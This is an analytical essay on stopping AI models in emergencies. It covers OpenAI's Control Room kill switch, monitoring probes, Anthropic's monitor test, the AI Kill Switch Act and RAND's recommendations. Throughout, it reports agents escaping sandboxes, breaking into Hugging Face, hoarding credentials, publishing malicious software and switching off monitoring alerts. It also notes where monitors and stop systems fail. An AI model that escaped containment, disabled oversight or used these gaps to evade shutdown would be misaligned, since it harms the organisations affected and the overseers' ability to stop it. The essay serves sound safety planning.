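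OpenAI says that up to 35 seconds can pass between the stop order and the last output. The delay occurs because the system stores permissions temporarily to handle the volume of requests, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. Raj reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026) that the company put the check in the computers that run the models because researchers' own programs vary too much and change too often to hold a critical safeguard. Jobs that use agents also need an approved safety case, a written argument that the work is safe enough to run.

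The 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the order. During the Hugging Face incident, responders took five and a half hours after the 19 July alert to begin stopping the tests, and Control Room alone would not have shortened that delay. It would probably have helped more with the search for every running copy of the research model, which took ten days. Staff now have a register of jobs, and a job that isn't on it should get no output.

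If Control Room stops working, whether through a fault or sabotage, the computers reject all requests until it is running again. Engineers call this failing closed. A similar design choice worsened the accident at Fukushima Daiichi, where the Unit 1 cooling system closed its valves after losing power. The choice is simpler for a research job, because a model that produces no output is safe in almost any emergency.

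However, failing closed means that a faulty Control Room could halt all of OpenAI's most advanced research, and a team with a deadline would be tempted to run its model outside the system. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the company continually checks for models running this way. At the time of the announcement, the rule already applied to research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days.

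Control Room doesn't cover the models that serve the public. Raj reports that those run on more centralised computers, for which OpenAI already has other shutdown tools. It also couldn't stop a stolen copy, because a thief's computers would not check with it for permission. And it can't undo what an agent has already done. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research program may keep running after it loses access to the model. A program that an agent has planted on someone else's computer would also keep running. When one of Anthropic's models published a malicious software package, stopping the model would not have removed the package from the 15 computers that ran it.

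CIOL also reports that OpenAI has disclosed no independent test results, no count of the jobs it has stopped this way and no false-alarm rate. The 35-second figure is therefore the company's own, and outsiders have not tried the system. The design is still much better than the one at Buncefield, where the red stop button was not connected.

### Noticing in time

A fast stop is useful only if something triggers it. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how OpenAI now monitors the training and testing of its most advanced models. Probes look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, and other models then read its reasoning and tool use. Investigative agents can examine the full record of a run and decide whether a person should look at it.

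OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through the new monitoring, which raised an alert about half an hour after the agents escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. That would have been early enough. But the people who improved the monitoring already knew what had happened in July, so, like a capping stack, it may be best suited to the accident that prompted it.

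The 20 September incident is better evidence, because the agent found a way out that the staff had not expected. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is a very large improvement on July, although it is only one case.

OpenAI's August rule gives responders 30 minutes to show that an alert is false before they must pause the activity. If the alert arrives 15 minutes after a model escapes and responders use the full 30 minutes, the model stops about 46 minutes after its escape. At the rate agents read stored passwords and keys in July, they could read about 130 in that time.

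Most of the 46 minutes is spent deciding. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". The company's guidelines for reinforcement learning, published on 29 September and summarised in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, already recommend an alert that calls someone and pauses the affected run automatically. Pausing first and investigating afterwards would cut the 46 minutes to about 16. If the alert was false, the company would lose at most half an hour of work on that run, which is a small loss unless false alarms are very common.

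Anthropic has published results from a test in which it ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks it had designed. Axios reports that the monitoring missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. It must have caught the other 12 between one and nine times each, so its chance of catching a randomly chosen attack on a single try was between 23% and 47%.

The 20 attacks that the monitoring missed every time are more worrying than that average. If it had an independent 50% chance of catching each attack on each try, it would miss a given attack ten times in a row about once in 1,000, so almost none of the 40 attacks would be missed every time. The misses must therefore have had causes that repetition did not remove, and running the same monitor again would add little protection against those attacks. A monitor that works differently might help. Anthropic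 made the attacks for this test, so they were probably harder to catch than ordinary misbehaviour. The figures come from Anthropic's risk report on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several more weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed.

Models can also interfere with the alerts that responders rely on. In October OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened an internal monitoring system and turned off some of its alerts while doing two coding tasks. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it doesn't "yet have a satisfying explanation". The agents may have turned off the alerts only because they got in the way of their work, but responders would be affected in the same way as if the agents had meant to hide.

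### Stopping a model on other people's computers

Companies that use AI agents made by others also need a way to stop them. MuleSoft, a part of the software company Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch. According to Axios, a customer can use it to halt one request, one agent or everything running on the customer's account. It then blocks the credentials, such as passwords and keys, that the agent needs to act. Salesforce says the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but this is the seller's own claim. The customer can also block only the credentials it knows about, so an agent that had collected spare passwords, as OpenAI's did in July, might continue with those.

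In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed going further and building the control into the chips. Advanced AI chips would run only with a valid licence, which the issuer could withdraw. Withdrawing it could stop a stolen copy of a model, or one whose developer had published the weights, as long as the copy needed licensed chips. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need strengthening against sophisticated attacks. Countries with access to the chips would also have to agree to build the mechanism into all of them. Chips already in use without it would remain outside the scheme for years. The licensing system could also become a common cause of failure, because an attacker who took it over could switch off many harmless systems at once.

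### Rehearsing the response and rehearsing the aftermath

Axios reported in October 2026 that AI developers rehearse catastrophic incidents. Rehearsals can cover the technical work, which consists of noticing that a model is misbehaving, deciding to stop it, and finding every copy. They can also cover political decisions, including when to tell the organisations affected, what to say to ministers and reporters, and when to resume work.

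OpenAI was slow to report the Medicare breach to the Australian government, which shows that the political response to a crisis needs practice too. If executives had worked through such a case in a meeting, they might have discovered that nobody was responsible for telling those affected. They would not have learned whether a stop order reaches every computer. A company that says it rehearses catastrophes should therefore say whether it rehearsed the political response or the technical one.

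Scripted exercises leave out most of what makes an emergency hard, but AI developers could hold realistic technical drills more easily than almost any older industry. A developer can put a harmless program that behaves like an escaping agent into an ordinary training run on a random night and measure the time until the program's output stops. The developer could repeat the drill every month with a different on-call team, because the reactor crews at Halden differed so much in speed. In a harder version, the developer would first disable one of the monitors.

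OpenAI's September guidelines recommend that developers test the barrier itself in a similar way, by using partly trained versions of their own models to attack the isolated environments and look for gaps, after checking that this is safe. Such an attack tests whether a model can get out. Testing the response would require letting a simulated escape succeed and leaving the people on duty to deal with it.

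### The AI Kill Switch Act

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives in July 2026, after the Hugging Face incident. According to news coverage reposted by Lieu's office, the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model that endangers human life or the economy. The power would apply in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model carries out a risky action that its developer did not intend.

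Developers would also have to maintain the technical means to slow a model down or shut it off, according to Unleash, a software company. This duty would probably have mattered more in 2026 than the power to give orders. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped their tests voluntarily once they believed the evidence. A government department could hardly have acted sooner, because it would first have needed to hear of the problem, and Australia's government learned of the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened. But a legal duty to have a working way to shut models down might have revealed earlier that OpenAI could not quickly find every version of its research model.

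The power to give orders would matter if a company refused to stop. All the shutdowns in 2026 involved research or testing. Switching off a product that millions of people pay for would cost far more, and managers might wait for better evidence even when waiting endangered the public. Alaska had a similar power over Alyeska, but its officials hardly considered using it because the consequences seemed too large. Officials would be more likely to use their power over AI companies if they could order a partial restriction, such as removing a model's internet access. The duty described in Unleash includes slowing a model down, which would make such an order easier to carry out.

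A distant official can also give an order that would make an emergency worse, as when a TEPCO executive in Tokyo told the superintendent at Fukushima Daiichi to stop pumping seawater. A mistaken order to stop a model would usually do less damage than a mistaken order to stop cooling a reactor. But it would still do harm if hospitals or power companies depended on the model, so they would need a plan for working without it.

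### RAND's proposals

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examined this problem for the research organisation RAND in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a year before the Hugging Face incident. They define loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. They found that governments and developers had no common way to recognise such an event. Developers relied mostly on tests before release and on their own monitoring, with little checking by outsiders. Tests can miss problems because a model may behave differently in a test than in use. They also found that the companies' safety frameworks set no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

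Their recommendations divide the work among developers, governments and outside researchers. These are the main ones for developers and governments.

| Stage | Developers | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Create standard tests for warning signs and make them more reliable | Agree with developers on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, share information, and track computing resources |
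| Escalation | Write clear escalation protocols and hold regular exercises | Consider compulsory incident reports, and protect employees who raise concerns |
| Containment | Prepare measures that are quick and flexible, and study new ones | Strengthen the protection of model weights |

Nobody has tested the proposals as a package, but the events of 2026 partly test the diagnosis. OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June, as one would expect at a company without clear thresholds. Developers and governments have since acted on some of the recommendations. California now requires incident reports, OpenAI has written a rule for pausing after an alert, and Control Room is quick.

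The recommendation on thresholds is the most useful for a contingency plan, and a developer could carry it out with a short list of rules. For example, if an isolated agent reaches the internet, the developer stops that run. If the same model escapes a second time, in any run, the developer stops all of that model's runs. If there is evidence that an agent has entered another organisation's computers, the developer calls that organisation and the government the same day. The second rule would have stopped the model by 8 July, when agents reached the internet again, provided that somebody had noticed. The break-in at Hugging Face began three days later.

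A plan also needs rules for restarting, because staff may hesitate to stop work if they expect to shut down the company's research indefinitely. Stopping is easier if they know most work will be back within days. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused the use of its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of executing code fairly quickly, then checked the other jobs one by one.

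Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. They consider ordinary cybersecurity tools, such as firewalls and malware detection, essential but possibly insufficient. This risk makes early detection more urgent and means that a developer can't rely on even a good stop system for every kind of escape.

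### How far the comparison with older industries holds

AI developers have begun to use terms from nuclear safety. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, applies the term "defence in depth" to four kinds of measure: training models to behave as intended, isolating them, blocking dangerous actions, and monitoring. The ideas behind the term apply fairly well to AI, because serious failures are rare in any single run and one cause can make several layers fail, as happened in 2026 when testers switched off filters and monitoring together.

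OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of AI capability. AI developers also lack failure data. Norway's regulator has records of valve tests going back to 2005, and a valve of the same type behaves much as it did then. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a failure rate measured on one model may be wrong for the next. This weakens any calculation used to dismiss an AI accident as too unlikely to plan for. Plans that assume the barrier has failed are less affected, because planners don't need to know how often it fails.

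A more basic difference is that a model, unlike petrol, may act against the people trying to stop it. Older industries do have some experience with opponents. American nuclear plants include armed attacks in their exercises, and the staff at Zaporizhzhia have kept nuclear fuel cool while armies damaged the plant's power lines. AI developers should learn from this experience as well as from the industry's work on equipment such as valves. Because a model may resist, the response should not depend on anything it can reach. Responders need a way to talk to each other, a list of running jobs and a stop order, none of which the model can read or change. OpenAI's September guidelines apply the same principle to evidence by recommending that agents' records be stored in a form that nobody can alter afterwards.

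An AI incident may also develop faster than people can respond. For this reason, nuclear reactors already rely on automatic equipment when a large cooling pipe breaks. An automatic stop for AI models would follow the same practice, and it is technically easier to build than an emergency cooling system.

The comparison with high-hazard industries is least helpful to a planner when a model's weights have been published. Once thousands of people have copied a model, its developer cannot shut off the copies, and Somani and colleagues note that people can modify such a model with little oversight. Spilled oil is also hard to recover, and crews recovered very little of it at Macondo or in Alaska, but oil gradually breaks down, while a file can be copied without limit. Most of the useful contingency planning for such a model therefore falls to the people it might harm. They can repair their software,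 watch their networks and prepare hospitals, much as the Alaskan fishermen protected their hatcheries with booms.

AI developers have one large advantage over reactor operators, who must keep cooling the fuel for years after a shutdown. A model that has lost access to computing power does nothing, and 35 seconds is short by the standards of any industry. The advantage disappears if the model has copied itself elsewhere, and Axios points out that a powerful system may run across many computers with no single off switch. Developers therefore have a strong reason to stop a suspicious job while it is still running entirely on their own machines, even if the evidence is weak.

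### Whether the effort belongs in prevention

Someone could accept all of this and still think that developers should spend nearly all their effort on prevention, which the IAEA also puts first. A weak model that escapes does little harm, so a bad response to it matters little. A very capable one might evade any response, and Axios reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. On this view, a contingency plan matters only for models between those extremes, and the money would do more good in research on making models trustworthy.

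The argument is probably right about a model far more capable than today's, but the models of 2026 seem to lie between the extremes. They could break into real organisations, but they stopped when people shut them down. Nobody knows how long this period will last, but a stop system built now is useful during it.

The chance that a run causes serious harm is roughly the chance that the model escapes multiplied by the chance that the response comes too late. If we invent figures of one in 1,000 and one in two, the result is one in 2,000, and halving either figure reduces it to one in 4,000. A developer should therefore work on whichever is easier to halve. After years of work on prevention and little on response, that is likely to be the chance of a late response, since some of the largest gains come from a written rule and a person on call.

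This calculation fails if the models most likely to escape are also the ones most likely to defeat the response. The second figure would then be close to one for those models, and better drills would hardly change it. The 20 simulated attacks that Anthropic's monitoring never caught are a mild example of the problem. They are a reason to keep most of the effort on prevention, but planning a response is still worthwhile because it costs much less.

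Good responses also improve prevention, because responders learn where a barrier was weak. The Insider reports that OpenAI paused training after the September incident and had disconnected the models from the internet by the time it resumed on 1 October.
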